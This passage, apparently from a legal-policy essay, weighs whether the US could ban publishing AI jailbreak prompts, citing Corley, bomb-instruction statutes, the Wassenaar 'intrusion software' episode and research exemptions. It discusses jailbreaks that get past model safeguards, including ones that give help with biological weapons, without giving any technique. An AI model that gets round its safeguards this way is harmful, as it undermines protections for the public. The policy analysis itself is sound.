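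Supporters of a ban can reply that a jailbreak is more like a tool than an opinion, because the reader only has to paste it into a model to use it. US courts have accepted a similar argument about software. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld an order that stopped a website from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. The court agreed that code is a form of speech but allowed the government to regulate what the code does. A prompt is a harder case because it is written in plain English and people also read it to understand how a model fails.

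Federal law also offers a precedent for restricting instructions. It is a crime to teach someone to make a bomb or a weapon of mass destruction if the teacher intends the instructions to be used in a violent crime or knows that the learner plans to use them that way. A similar law for jailbreaks could survive a court challenge, but it would not cover hobbyists who mean no harm and don't know who will read their posts. A law without the requirement of intent or knowledge could reach them, but it would be much easier to challenge.

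Any ban would also need a workable definition. A law against "prompts that bypass safeguards" would cover the rewordings that doctors and novelists use when a model refuses a legitimate request. A law limited to universal jailbreaks that give real help with, say, biological weapons would be easier to defend, but a court would need experts to test the prompt, and the same prompt might no longer work a month later because the developer had changed the model.

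An overly broad rule has already affected researchers. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, added restrictions on "intrusion software". Moussouris, who served on the US expert group, writes that the wording accidentally covered people who reported flaws or responded to attacks. The group spent years negotiating exemptions. A ban on jailbreak prompts could similarly stop a tester from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness.

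Supporters of a ban would generally exempt research, but lawmakers would then have to define who counts as a researcher. An exemption for universities and security companies would leave out the amateurs who have found many of the weaknesses. Lawmakers could include them by exempting anyone with good intentions, but criminals could claim to have good intentions too.

Critics also say a ban would drive sharing into private groups, though supporters can fairly answer that fewer people would find the techniques there. A government can get part of this benefit without a ban, because websites can remove dangerous prompts under their own rules. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, and a mistaken removal does much less damage than a mistaken prosecution.
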